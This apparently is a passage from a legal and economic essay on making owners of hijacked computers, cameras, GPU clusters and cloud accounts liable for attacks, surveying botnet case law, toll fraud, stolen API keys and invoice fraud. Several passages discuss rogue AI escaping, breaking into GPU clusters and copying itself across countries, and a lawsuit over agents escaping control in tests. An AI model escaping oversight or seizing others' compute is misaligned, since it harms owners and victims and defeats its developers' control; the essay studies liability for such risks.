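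Varian also adds an attacker, whose cost of effort is *d* and who gains *w* if the system fails. When the defender's ratio *c*/*v* is lower than the attacker's ratio *d*/*w*, the attacker gives up. Otherwise the defender has to make the greatest possible effort, and the attacker keeps going. Liability helps by increasing *v*. An owner with $10,000 at stake and a cost of $1,000 per unit has a ratio of 0.1, which is too high to discourage an attacker whose ratio is 0.05. Liability for another $30,000 reduces the owner's ratio to 0.025, and the attacker gives up. But the worm that Guan and colleagues built ran on stolen hardware, so its attacks cost almost nothing. If *d* is close to zero, no realistic amount of liability would stop the attacker.

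### Vendors, patches and security standards

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) examines liability for software vendors. In its model, a vendor sets a price, and users decide whether to buy the product and whether to install its patches, the updates that fix security flaws. Installing a patch costs the user something, and every unpatched user increases the risk to all the others. Some attacks are zero-day, meaning they exploit a flaw before the vendor has released a patch. The software's quality is fixed in the short run, but in the long run the vendor can invest in making it more secure.

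They compare three policies. Loss liability makes the vendor compensate users for their losses. Patch liability makes the vendor pay the cost of patching, and does not penalise users who fail to patch. Under security standards, the government requires a certain level of investment in security.

In the short run, loss liability fails to improve social welfare, meaning the total value of the software minus the costs it causes. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, August's short account of the work, explains that a liable vendor tends to raise its price to reduce the number of users and therefore the losses it must pay for. In the long run, loss liability can improve both security and welfare if zero-day attacks are rare enough, but standards can do better. If zero-day attacks are common and patching isn't too expensive, the best policy is for the vendor to pay part of the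 cost of patching, which it could do by giving a discount to customers who agree to patch.

The recommendations in August and Tunca (2013), in *Comments on Incentives To Adopt Improved Cybersecurity Practices*, apply this work to internet providers:

| Situation | Cheap to maintain security | Expensive to maintain security |
|---|---|---|
| Short run, few zero-day attacks | No extra liability | Subsidies for maintenance |
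| Short run, many zero-day attacks | Subsidies for maintenance | No extra liability |
| Long run, few zero-day attacks | Standards | Standards |
| Long run, many zero-day attacks | Subsidies for maintenance | Standards |

These results count against holding manufacturers and providers liable, but less than they seem to. In the model, the losses fall on the vendor's own customers, who can refuse to buy an insecure product, so the vendor already has some reason to invest in security. Patients who need an ambulance are not the camera manufacturer's customers and cannot put any pressure on it.

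*Network Software Security and User Incentives* (August and Tunca, 2006) compares policies for users. For paid software, a rebate for patching works best when the security risk and the cost of patching are both high, and leaving users alone is best when either is low. For free software, a tax on use is usually best because it discourages people who would run the program without patching it. In their 2013 comments, August and Tunca add that requiring every user to patch is likely to be ineffective for paid software, though whether a mandate for critical infrastructure would help is still an open question.

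None of these policies makes users who skip a patch pay for the harm to others, so the models do not test Buterin's idea directly. Their results suggest, though, that helping owners secure their machines can work better than making someone pay afterwards. That may become more important if AI makes zero-day attacks common, because even careful owners would have no patch to install.

### Keeping AI developers liable too

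Owner liability can be added to developer liability without replacing it. Buterin suggests owners as an additional target, and a court could hold both parties responsible. Suppose an AI company's model escapes, breaks into a university's GPU cluster and causes a catastrophe. Making only the university pay would seem perverse, because the company created the danger and could have contained the model. It would also give the company less reason to be careful next time.

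If the company and the university are both liable, the amount each must pay affects whether they take precautions. Suppose the company could prevent $1 million of expected harm by spending $600,000. If the court always split the damages equally, the precaution would save the company only $500,000, so the company would not take it. If each had to pay the full loss, the company would take the precaution, but the victims would receive twice what they had lost. Varian notes that excessive payments could even tempt people to get themselves injured. The state could avoid this by collecting the extra money as a fine. A negligence rule would also solve the problem, because a careless company would have to pay the whole loss if the university had taken reasonable care.

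California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion targets the developer and seeks money for the state. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta accuses them of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

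The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money, any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties for the two defendants would total only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but the orders and the loss of profits may well matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

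The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". This resembles the least-cost avoider argument, since OpenAI could isolate its tests more cheaply than everyone else could prepare for an escape. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

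Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Foreseeability matters in negligence cases because a court will not expect anyone to guard against a danger that nobody could have anticipated. The law professor Ryan Calo doubts that a criminal case over such an attack would succeed, because it would require the company to have been at least reckless (quoted in Tech Policy Lab, *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says*, 2026). But he thinks it "shouldn't be so hard" to prove that someone could have anticipated a similar incident, now that such attacks have begun. By the same reasoning, the owner of a large GPU cluster would now find it hard to argue that it had no reason to expect a break-in by an AI.

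## What the botnet debate concluded about suing owners

Lawyers have argued since 2000 about whether the owner of a hijacked computer should pay for an attack made with it. In February of that year, floods of traffic knocked out the websites of Yahoo, Amazon, CNN, eBay and Dell. The attacker was a 15-year-old from a suburb of Montreal who called himself Mafiaboy. According to *Suing the Insecure* (Henderson and Yarbrough, 2002), he was no computer genius and used tools that other people had written. Before the attacks, he broke into many computers, preferring those at universities because they were often insecure and had spare computing power.

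Estimates of what the attacks cost vary widely. Henderson and Yarbrough cite an estimate of up to $1.7 billion, while *More Is Different* (2020), by the law professor Robert Heverly, puts the loss at a little over $2 million. Mafiaboy could not have paid either sum. A court sentenced him to eight months in juvenile detention and ordered him to donate $250 to charity.

The universities did have money. In July 2000, two lawyers at Simpson Thacher pointed out that the owners of such "zombies" might be the only identifiable "deep pockets" for a victim to sue. Their article, *Dealing With Liability Risks To Owners of Computers Used in Denial of Service Attacks* (Bourque and Bell, 2000), was an early discussion of what commentators had begun to call downstream liability. That September, an industry group warned companies and internet providers that pleading ignorance might not protect them, as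 Greene (2000) reported in *Forum members warn of DDoS legal liability*.

### Duty to a stranger

A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the owner owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. Courts consider duty first, and a judge who finds none can dismiss the case before trial.

Under American law, anyone who creates a risk of physical harm normally owes a duty to those it might hurt, even strangers, but someone who only fails to protect a stranger from a criminal normally owes no duty unless a statute or a special relationship requires it. The accounting firm with the hijacked camera fits both descriptions, because it created a risk by connecting an insecure device to the internet and then failed to stop a criminal from misusing it. Heverly finds no clear answer on which rule applies in the Restatement (Third)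 of Torts, an influential summary of American law, and some courts reject the Restatement's approach to duty anyway.

Other courts weigh several factors, which in New Jersey are the relationship between the parties, the nature of the risk, the defendant's opportunity and ability to take care, and the public interest. The firm has no relationship with the ambulance service, which counts against a duty, but it could easily have changed the password, which counts in favour of one.

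Henderson and Yarbrough think courts should almost always find a duty. They compare the owner of an unpatched computer to a motorist who keeps driving a recalled car that is known to lose control. Heverly objects that a faulty car is dangerous whenever its owner drives it, whereas a hijacked computer works normally and hurts nobody until the attacker uses it. He thinks a better comparison is a car parked with the key in the ignition, which a thief steals and crashes into someone.

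Courts have disagreed about such cases. California courts have looked for special circumstances, which they found when someone left a 26-ton bulldozer unlocked and unattended, and when a dealer regularly left keys in the cars on its lot. Leaving a key in a car in an unattended lot was not enough by itself. By analogy, the operator of a large GPU cluster is more likely to owe a duty than the owner of a camera, because a hijacked cluster can do much more damage.

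### Foreseeability and the attacker's crime

After the attacks of 2000, Henderson and Yarbrough considered it "absolutely foreseeable" that people would use insecure computers to harm others. This is true of attacks in general, but an accounting firm could hardly have foreseen that its hijacked camera would help shut down an ambulance service. Canadian courts also require a "close and direct" relationship between the parties. Chandler's *Liability for Botnet Attacks* (2006) proposes relaxing this requirement for the internet, where an insecure network can injure people anywhere in the world. Chandler accepts that this would create a broader duty than tort law has traditionally imposed.

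The owner can also blame the attacker. Courts often used to hold that someone else's deliberate crime ended the liability of a person who had been careless earlier. In a 1910 Kentucky case, a man threw a match onto leaking gasoline. The court held that the company transporting the gasoline would escape liability if he had meant to start a fire, but not if he had been careless.

Modern courts are more likely to ask whether the defendant should have expected the crime. Chandler notes that Canadian courts have held landlords responsible when poor security exposed tenants to attack by strangers. The attacker's crime is therefore a weak defence for an owner who knew the equipment was insecure. The same would probably hold if the attacker were an AI.

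### Causation and purely economic loss

The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's carelessness. If the accounting firm had secured its camera, the attacker would still have had 49,999 other devices, and the dispatch system would still have failed. Every other owner could make the same argument.

Courts have a second test for cases like this. In a 1920 Minnesota case, a fire the defendant carelessly started merged with another fire and destroyed a house. The defendant argued that the house would have burned down anyway. The court held that it was enough for the defendant's carelessness to be a substantial factor in the harm. But one camera is 0.002 per cent of the devices in the ambulance attack, which is hard to call substantial.

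Henderson and Yarbrough anticipate the defense that the attacker would have used someone else's computer anyway. They reply that an owner should not escape liability just because many others are equally insecure. This is a good answer to the claim that the owner behaved no worse than anyone else, but it does not show that a single camera made any difference to the attack.

Chandler expects some victims to face a further obstacle, because courts generally do not award damages for purely economic loss, meaning lost money without injury to a person or damage to property. A shop whose website goes down, for instance, loses sales, customers' goodwill and staff time. Courts adopted the rule against such damages partly because one careless act could otherwise create unlimited liability, but they make exceptions. In *Union Oil v. Oppen*, fishermen recovered lost profits from oil companies after a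 spill. Chandler argues that the internet is a similar shared resource, and that the parties best able to protect it have too little reason to do so.

Heverly thinks the rule is less of a problem in the United States. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court accepted that a company sending automated requests to eBay's servers could physically harm them by using up their capacity. An attack that overwhelms a server should meet that test easily. The rule also would not stop the families of patients who died when the ambulances failed to arrive from suing. It would matter for Buterin's proposal mainly if the catastrophe were financial, such as the collapse of a payment system.

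A claim is most likely to fail on duty or causation, because a typical hijacked machine contributes so little to the attack. Henderson and Yarbrough expected neither causation nor damage to be unusually contentious, which was optimistic for an attack using tens of thousands of devices.

### The lawsuits that failed to arrive

Henderson and Yarbrough called it a "virtual certainty" that negligence lawsuits would soon be common. The closest case in this literature began before they wrote. On 1 February 2001 an attack hit C.I. Host, a Texas web host with 90,000 customers. C.I. Host sued parties it accused of carrying out the attack or allowing someone else to do so. The defendants replied that they were also victims of a hacker. TaoSecurity's *Holding Owners of Compromised Computers Responsible* (2003) recounts that a judge issued an order at C.I. Host's request, but the case never went to trial.

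Henderson and Yarbrough, Chandler, and Heverly cite no judgment that made the owner of a hijacked computer pay the victim of an attack. Some owners may still have paid, since the articles might not mention private settlements or minor local cases. Heverly cites a 2014 case in which a federal court in New York upheld a recommendation of damages, but the defendant was the alleged attacker.

Henderson and Yarbrough suggest that victims avoid suing because a lawsuit draws attention to how insecure the internet is, and because a company that sues may later find its own computers used in an attack. Practitioners also doubted that victims would win. When someone on a mailing list for network operators asked about suing the owners of attacking machines, Pooser (2005), in *Compromised machines liable for damage?*, expected it to be hard to convince a jury that running software three months out of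 date was gross negligence.

Chandler rejects suing individual users as inefficient because there are too many of them and many live abroad. She also cites prices of 5 to 10 cents per hijacked computer, so an attacker who lost one could replace it cheaply. She would sue internet providers instead, including universities that run their own networks. AOL, the most infected provider at the time, had about 5 per cent of the world's hijacked computers, and a court could more plausibly call that contribution substantial than a single user's. Chandler wants providers to enforce software updates and block attacks as they leave the network, although she worries about subscribers' privacy and expects some botnets to move to other countries.

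Providers might respond that the victim should have bought protection. Chandler thinks this argument would probably have failed in 2006, when specialist services cost around $12,000 a month and it was unclear whether they could stop every attack. The argument becomes stronger as protection gets cheaper and more common.

### Heverly's three groups of owners

Heverly would sort owners into groups, which he calls "communities of interest", rather than have courts hold all owners liable or give them all immunity. He would group them mainly by how much computing and network capacity they control, but would also consider why they use the internet, how much they understand about it and what experience they have had.

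Large operators would owe a duty to take reasonable care. They can do the most damage, they usually make money from being online, and they can hire people to secure their systems. Laws that protect medical and financial data already require many of them to take some security measures.

Small owners would owe a duty only if their equipment played a significant part in the attack. In practice, the target would have to be small too, because a few home computers cannot overwhelm a large website. Heverly expects this to keep the damages low. He also doubts that securing a home computer is as easy as it sounds. Updates can break other programs, so cautious people wait before installing them, and no update protects against a flaw that nobody has discovered. If households risked a ruinous lawsuit from a company like Amazon, some might stop using the internet.

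The judge would decide whether an owner in the middle group looks more like a large operator or a household. If that isn't clear, the case could go ahead, and the owner could still win by showing that it took reasonable care or that its machines contributed too little. Heverly accepts that some medium-sized owners would have to pay for a defence even if they won.

To measure an owner's contribution, the court would estimate the total traffic that hit the target, then add up what all of that owner's machines could have sent, given their connection speeds. Heverly mentions 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the computers in an attack as possible thresholds but doesn't choose one.

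Suppose that an attack reaches 500 gigabits per second. Of this, 350 gigabits come from 35,000 household cameras that send 10 megabits each, 50 come from a university and 100 come from a hosting firm, which rents out space on its servers. (These numbers are invented.)

A household with one camera supplied 0.002 per cent of the traffic and would owe no duty. If 20 such cameras were enough to take a village bakery's website offline, each household would have supplied 5 per cent of the traffic and might owe a duty. The bakery would lose a few days' orders, but an attack on a rural clinic with an equally weak connection could kill patients.

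The university supplied 10 per cent. Heverly would count non-profit organisations as large operators if they control enough capacity, so the university would probably owe a duty for its own computers. Students' laptops are harder to classify, because the university runs the network but the students own the machines. Henderson and Yarbrough would also expect more from a university with hundreds of computers than from a home user, who might only have to install updates and a firewall that cost about $40 at the time.

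The hosting firm supplied 20 per cent and sells internet services, so the case for imposing a duty on it is the clearest. It could still win by proving it took reasonable care. If it lost, it might owe a fifth of the damages or all of them, depending on how the state divides liability.

Nobody would owe anything for the 70 per cent that came from households, unless the law made the larger defendants cover it. Heverly sees some advantage in leaving victims partly uncompensated, because it encourages likely targets to buy protection. This works better for an online shop than for a patient waiting for an ambulance. Exempting households also removes the incentive that Buterin wanted them to have.

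Heverly designed the test for floods of traffic, so it only partly fits a rogue AI. The test is based on capacity, so the operator of a hijacked GPU cluster would clearly owe a duty. But it would miss the water company technician's laptop, which is dangerous because of the systems it can reach.

### Proposals for new legislation

South Korea considered regulating owners directly. In July 2009, DDoS attacks affected more than 80,000 Korean computers. According to *Online Security Steps Criticized as Excessive* (Kim, 2009), the telecommunications regulator then planned to make internet providers check their customers' devices and restrict or cut off anyone without the required security software. Officials could also shut down infected computers and, with the owner's consent, inspect them. An employee of a telecommunications company doubted that anyone could define how serious an attack must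 be to justify cutting people off.

A bill in the National Assembly went further. Virus Bulletin's *South Korea proposes to make security software mandatory* (2011) describes a "Zombie PC Prevention Bill" that was before a committee in March 2011 and had 11 sponsors, nine of them from the majority party. It would have made security software compulsory and let officials search suspected offenders' computers without a warrant. Critics noted that such software does not stop every infection. Techdirt's *South Korea Wants To Mandate Everyone Must Install 'Security' Software* (2011) added that the government would choose which programs to approve and could use its powers to spy on companies.

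A law like this avoids the problem of causation, because officials can penalise a missing program without linking it to an attack. But it requires the kind of central control that Buterin hoped to avoid.

In 2015 Robert Knake, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, proposed something much closer to Buterin's rule. In *Cleaning Up U.S. Cyberspace*, he asked Congress to let the victim of a DDoS attack sue the owner of any participating machine if the owner had been warned and failed to stop it. He modeled the proposal on a law that let businesses sue senders of junk faxes for $500 per violation in small-claims court. He says the junk fax problem then disappeared almost overnight.

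The statute would create the duty that courts might otherwise refuse to find, and owners who had been warned could not claim ignorance. If Congress also copied the fixed sum, the victim would not have to prove how much harm each camera did. If 1,000 of the 50,000 owners in the ambulance attack had ignored a warning, they would owe $500,000 in total, but no household would be ruined by its $500 share.

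However, people who send junk faxes do it on purpose and can stop, whereas the owner of a hijacked camera has to find the right device and repair it. This is why Knake also wanted a privately funded centre to help individuals and small businesses. The accounting firm also might not read a warning until the six-hour attack was over, and the AI model that copied itself across four countries in Palisade's demonstration needed less than three hours. Knake's rule would therefore do more to get rid of established botnets than to stop a fast new attack.

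In *Zero Botnets*, Healey and Knake (2018) addressed their recommendations to governments and companies. They proposed holding countries responsible for harm that botnets on their territory cause abroad. Device makers would meet security standards, including a different password for each device, and shops would refuse to sell products that fell short. A permanent organisation with about $10 million a year would dismantle botnets, a job that companies and police forces currently do alongside their other work.

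Healey and Knake also say that owners are hard to identify. An investigator can usually trace an infected device only as far as the internet provider. American law stops providers from giving customers' details to third parties, and even government agencies need a subpoena. Attackers can also fake the address their traffic appears to come from.

Internet providers can identify their own customers, so Healey and Knake want to give them a reason to act. Each provider would have an allowance of infected devices, and one that exceeded it would pay a fee or buy credits from a provider with a cleaner network, much as factories trade pollution permits. The provider would tell a household about an infection and keep the device off the wider internet until someone had cleaned it, but the household would not have to pay for the attack.

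## Where owners of hijacked systems already pay

Some owners of hijacked systems already pay, though lawsuits against the owners of botnet machines never became common. Businesses pay for calls that hackers make through their telephone exchanges, and cloud customers are billed when an intruder uses their accounts. A company can also lose the price of its goods when a criminal gets into its email and sends a false invoice. Buterin's rule depends on owners taking more care when they have to pay, and these cases partly test whether they do.

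### Hacked telephone exchanges

Many offices have a private branch exchange (PBX), a switch that connects their phones to one another and to outside lines. By the late 1980s, some had a remote access feature that let travelling employees make long-distance calls at the company's expense. An employee dialled the office, typed in a code and got an outside line. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC 1993) explained that criminals used computers to find the code. They could then call anywhere in the world, and the phone company billed the PBX's owner.

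Criminals today can profit from a hijacked phone system even if there is no one they want to call. According to the Global Leaders' Forum's *2025 GLF Fraud Report* (2025), an intruder typically uses software to make many calls to expensive numbers through the victim's system in a very short time. The intruder then takes a share of what those numbers charge.

Jiffy Lube, an American car-servicing chain, installed a PBX with remote access at its Baltimore headquarters in 1988 and chose "LUBE" as the access code. By its account, a hacker found the number with a random dialler, broke the code and posted the number and code on an electronic bulletin board. Jiffy Lube refused to pay $55,727 for the resulting calls, and AT&T sued. AT&T's tariff, the terms it had filed with the FCC, made customers pay for calls that originated at their numbers. Jiffy Lube argued that these calls had originated at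 the hacker's phone.

In *American Telephone & Telegraph Co. v. Jiffy Lube International, Inc.* (1993), the U.S. District Court in Maryland ruled that Jiffy Lube had to pay AT&T for calls a hacker made through its phone system, because Jiffy Lube had installed the system that made them possible. The judge compared the hacker to someone who steals an office key and uses the phone. Courts had held customers responsible for unauthorised calls since 1915. Jiffy Lube also owed compound interest from November 1988, which added more than a third to the bill.

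New York City lost a larger case the same year. A technician at its Human Resources Administration had programmed the PBX so that a non-existent extension forwarded callers to an outside line. The number spread widely, and the agency received bills of $352,142 and $185,364 in consecutive months. In *AT&T v. New York City Human Resources Admin.* (1993), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York made the city pay and rejected its claim against Northern Telecom, which had sold and installed the PBX without a remote access feature.

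In the Maryland case, AT&T argued that only customers could choose their own equipment and security, and that they would have no reason to choose well if someone else paid for the calls. Jiffy Lube replied that AT&T knew about the hackers, had failed to warn it, and could fight them more easily because it controlled the network. The companies were arguing about who was the least-cost avoider, but the judge left that question to the FCC.

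The FCC had been looking at what each owner had done to prevent fraud. It held Chartways liable for calls to Pakistan because Chartways had taken no steps to detect or prevent them. It excused United Artists, which had bought call screening for its payphones and regularly reported suspicious calls, although it also helped that United Artists was not AT&T's customer for those calls. In its toll fraud proposal, the FCC suggested making phone companies warn their customers. It also asked whether to divide losses among owners, manufacturers and phone companies according to who could best have avoided, detected or controlled the fraud. Some large customers wanted the phone company to pay if it took more than 30 minutes to report suspicious traffic.

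The FCC never adopted these rules. In *Gerri Murphy Realty, Inc. v. AT&T Corporation* (2001), it held a Georgia estate agency liable for about $90,000 of calls and found that AT&T had no duty to warn its customers. By then AT&T had softened its terms. Its basic service capped a customer's liability at $25,000 for calls made before AT&T alerted the customer, and halved the charges if the customer noticed the fraud first. Other plans lowered the cap to $2,000 or zero. The FCC approved of these terms because they gave customers a reason to secure and monitor their systems. On the basic service, a customer who spotted $20,000 of fraud before AT&T did would pay $10,000, enough to hurt but not to ruin most businesses.

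### Did the bills make owners careful?

The rule that customers pay was more than 70 years old when Jiffy Lube chose its code, so liability alone had not made the company careful. The FCC thought that customers who did not know they could be liable were unlikely to protect themselves. Jiffy Lube did turn off remote access after it discovered the calls, and phone companies began to offer monitoring and insurance, such as MCI Detect and SprintGuard, presumably because some owners wanted them. But opponents of a more lenient rule for payphone owners told the FCC that, in some areas, only a minority of those owners had bought call screening and blocking.

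Calling cards, which let people charge calls to their own account from any phone, are a better comparison. Cardholders could lose at most $50 to fraud, and the phone company bore the rest. A group representing securities firms told the FCC that phone companies had cracked down on card fraud, so hackers had turned to PBXs. It said phone companies had no incentive to stop them there. If that is right, phone companies took more care where they bore the losses. However, AT&T pointed out that it could check each card call against a database but had no equivalent check for PBX calls, so part of the difference was technical. And if hackers moved to PBXs, better card security reduced total fraud by less than it reduced card fraud.

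Loss figures cannot show whether liability reduced toll fraud, because the telephone industry changed while business customers remained liable. In the early 1990s, estimates of all toll fraud in the United States ranged from $1 billion to $5 billion a year. Around 2001, AT&T counted 1,400 to 1,500 hacked phone systems a year, which cost the company and its customers about $15 million. The crime had become less common, but cheap internet calls had also made it less worthwhile.

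Recent figures are even less specific. The Communications Fraud Control Association, an industry body, uses a survey to estimate global losses. TNS's *The telecom fraud landscape in 2026* reports its estimates as $38.95 billion for 2023 and $41.82 billion for 2025, but these include text-message scams and faked caller numbers. The Global Leaders' Forum surveyed 32 international phone companies in 2025, and 52 per cent of respondents said fraudulent voice traffic had fallen over the previous year. Neither survey measures how carefully businesses protect their PBXs. Some phone companies still put the risk on these businesses, as the Canadian company Frontier Networks tells its customers in *Toll Fraud*.

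The telephone cases therefore give only modest support to Buterin's assumption. Owners responded to bills they had received or knew they might receive, but a liability rule had little effect on owners who had never heard of it.

### Stolen cloud credentials

Cloud customers are in a similar position, because the provider normally charges them for whatever anyone does with their credentials. In February 2026 someone obtained a three-person Mexican company's API key, a string of characters that lets a program use a paid service. According to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, the intruder ran up a bill of about $82,000 in two days, when the company usually paid Google $180 a month, and the company said Google had not offered to reduce the bill. According to VPNCentral's *Stolen Gemini API Key Turned $180 Bill to $82000 in Two Days*, Google's support staff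 cited "shared responsibility", the principle that the provider secures the cloud itself and customers secure their use of it.

Providers sometimes waive such bills. Weiss (2023), in *Google Cloud says it will reimburse customers up to $1 million*, describes a promise to cover the cost of attacks in which intruders use a customer's servers to mine cryptocurrency. Refunds for stolen AI usage have been less predictable. The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* reports that a developer named Danan was charged $10,138 despite having set spending caps, about $5,000 of it in the five minutes he spent looking for the cause. Google said it had found no evidence of fraud, and it had not refunded him when the article appeared. Another customer, who had answered Google's warning within 44 minutes, recovered $7,040 of a disputed $9,337. The Register's *Surprise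 AI bills leave AWS and Google Cloud users aghast* reports similar unexpected bills for Amazon's cloud customers.

The risk of a large bill gives owners a strong reason to be careful only if they know what to be careful about. *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a forum post by the person who runs a website for a family tyre shop in Brazil, describes one such bill. The site had used a Google Maps key since 2021. In late 2025 its owner switched on Google's Gemini models for a different project, which also gave the old Maps key access to them. The owner says Google gave no warning of this. The usual bill was $44 a month, but on 10 June 2026 Google charged the shop's credit card $7,500 within an hour, with another $6,500 pending.

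The shop could have restricted the key to Maps, but Google could protect all such customers at once. On 19 June, nine days after the shop's loss, Google stopped Gemini from accepting unrestricted keys. As with the insecure cameras, one change by the supplier could do more than thousands of owners acting separately. Making the owners pay was a slow way to prompt that change, though their complaints may have helped.

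The bills at least alerted customers to the break-ins, since a company that usually spends $180 a month will notice a bill for $82,000. A rogue AI might avoid detection by choosing a bigger victim, because a company that spends millions on computing might not notice the charge for a few extra GPUs.

### False invoices from hijacked mailboxes

A criminal who gets into a company's email can wait for the company to bill a customer, then send the same invoice with a different bank account number. If the customer pays the criminal, the company remains unpaid. Either the customer or the company whose email was hijacked has to bear the loss, and it is not always the company.

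Some American courts put the loss on the party that could best have prevented it. In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2014), criminals broke into both companies' email, and the buyer sent them about $570,000. A federal court in Florida made the buyer bear the loss because it had received conflicting payment instructions and had not phoned to check them. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker took over the mailbox of the seller's manager. An appeals court overturned a judgment requiring the buyer to pay about $736,000 a second time, and called for a trial on how careful each side had been.

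Under German law, paying the wrong account does not settle a debt, but courts then ask whether the seller breached a duty and owes the buyer damages that cancel the debt. In July 2023, the appeal court in Karlsruhe decided a case in which one company had bought a used car from another for €13,500. The genuine invoice arrived by email and an altered one followed two minutes later, according to Kloss (2023), in *Does a customer have to pay twice*. The buyer paid the altered invoice, and the court made it pay again. The court held that no law prescribed specific security measures for business email, and that the buyer had not shown that any lapse by the seller caused the loss.

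Wiedemann and Sorge (2023), in *Sicherheitsvorkehrungen beim Versand von E-Mails im geschäftlichen Verkehr*, think the court was too lenient with the seller. The forger had information from the original invoice, and other customers of the seller had also received forgeries, which suggests that someone had broken into the seller's systems. The court did not explain how else the forger could have sent the second email. Wiedemann and Sorge think the court might have had to compensate the buyer for at least part of the loss.

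In December 2024 the appeal court in Schleswig reached the opposite result. A contractor had installed a heating system for a private customer, who paid a forged version of the final invoice for €15,386. As Bahr (2025) explains in *Bei Rechnungsversand von E-Mails Ende-zu-Ende-Verschlüsselung Pflicht?*, the court held that the customer still owed the money but had a claim for damages that cancelled the debt. It found that the contractor had breached the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, by not using end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. The forgery had different colours and lacked the usual seal and QR code. The customer had noticed the new bank account, but the court did not expect a consumer to call about it.

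Bahr reconciles the rulings by pointing out that the Schleswig customer was a consumer, whereas both parties in Karlsruhe were companies. The Karlsruhe court held that the GDPR did not apply between them. Wiedemann and Sorge disagree, because business emails almost always contain people's names, so the distinction may not last. They also note that encryption keeps a message private but does not prove who sent it, and that a digital signature is more reliable for that purpose, so the Schleswig court may have required the wrong precaution. A judge applying Buterin's rule under a negligence standard could likewise require the wrong precaution for a camera or a GPU cluster.

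Two Austrian courts disagreed about who should bear the loss after a trading company paid €95,348 to criminals instead of to its Hungarian supplier of poppy-seed products. The first court split the loss equally because staff on both sides could have noticed that the sender's address had changed. The appeal court, the Oberlandesgericht Linz, made the buyer bear all of it, as it explains in *Cyberbetrug im Geschäftsverkehr* (2026). The attack had come through the supplier's systems, but the buyer could not prove that the supplier had been careless. One of the buyer's employees had doubted the new account details and could have checked them by phone.

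Bahr considers the Schleswig ruling plainly wrong, but his advice to companies suggests how they might respond to liability. He says they can move invoices to a secure website, email invoices up to an amount they can afford to lose and send larger ones by post, or ignore the ruling if they can live with the risk. Calabresi wanted people to weigh damages against precautions in this way. But this is one lawyer's advice, and we can't infer from it how many companies changed their practices.

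### When the victim is a stranger

In all these disputes, the parties had a contract or a tariff that served as one. AT&T did not have to show that Jiffy Lube owed it a duty of care or had been negligent, because the tariff already required the customer to pay. The loss was a known sum on a bill or an invoice, and the owner's name was on the account.

The patients in the ambulance example have none of these advantages. They have no contract with the camera owners, so their families would have to establish a duty of care. The families would also have to trace the owners and show how much of the harm each camera caused. The accounting firm receives nothing like a phone bill to alert it, so it might not learn of the attack until a lawyer makes contact.

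The firm does have a contract with its internet provider, which lawmakers could use to fill some of these gaps. The provider could add a fixed charge to the bill of any customer whose device took part in an attack, and halve it for customers who found the problem first, as AT&T did. The charge would be a known sum and would reach owners who never read about court cases. But it would cover only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe, and many households would probably learn of it only when they were first billed.

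## Choosing between strict liability and fault: animals, vehicles and guns

A lawmaker who wants to make the accounting firm liable to the ambulance patients has to choose between strict liability and negligence. Courts and legislatures have already faced this choice with escaped animals and with stolen vehicles and guns. Their answers differ a good deal, though many judges have been reluctant to make an owner pay for a stranger's crime.

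### Tigers and dogs

Under the Animals Act 1971, which applies in England and Wales, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable for any damage it does, however securely it was caged. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained.

The rule for dogs, horses and other ordinary animals is more complicated. The keeper pays if three conditions are met. The damage must have been likely, or likely to be severe. That likelihood must have been due to a characteristic that such animals do not normally have, or have only at particular times or in particular circumstances. And the keeper must have known about the characteristic. Lawyers have struggled with this wording for decades. A briefing from barristers at Deka Chambers (2021) quotes one appeal judge who called it "oracular and opaque"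 and another who called the drafting "grotesque".

A keeper is anyone who owns or possesses the animal, so if a thief takes a tiger, both the thief and the owner are keepers. The owner can escape liability if the damage was wholly the victim's fault, if the victim accepted the risk, or in some cases if the victim was trespassing. The Act contains no exception for an owner when a stranger lets the animal out. It exempts people who take in an animal only to stop it causing damage or to return it. A similar exemption would suit security researchers who take control of a botnet to shut it down.

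If the law treated a cluster of GPUs like a tiger, its operator would be liable even if a rogue AI got in through a flaw nobody knew about. If it treated the accounting firm's camera like a dog, the firm would be liable only if it knew the camera was unusually easy to break into. The dog rule would have two problems. Factory passwords are common on cheap cameras, so the firm could argue that its camera was no worse than others. The firm could also avoid liability by never paying for a security check, because it would become liable for any weaknesses the check revealed.

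### The blocked basin

English judges developed a strict rule for dangerous things other than animals in *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1860s case in which water from a mill's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. A person who brings onto their land something likely to do harm if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril". Steele and Merkin recount in *Insurance between neighbours* that the jurist Frederick Pollock called this a "duty of insuring safety" in 1886. He meant that the person who creates an extraordinary risk acts as the neighbours' insurer, whether or not that person has bought a policy.

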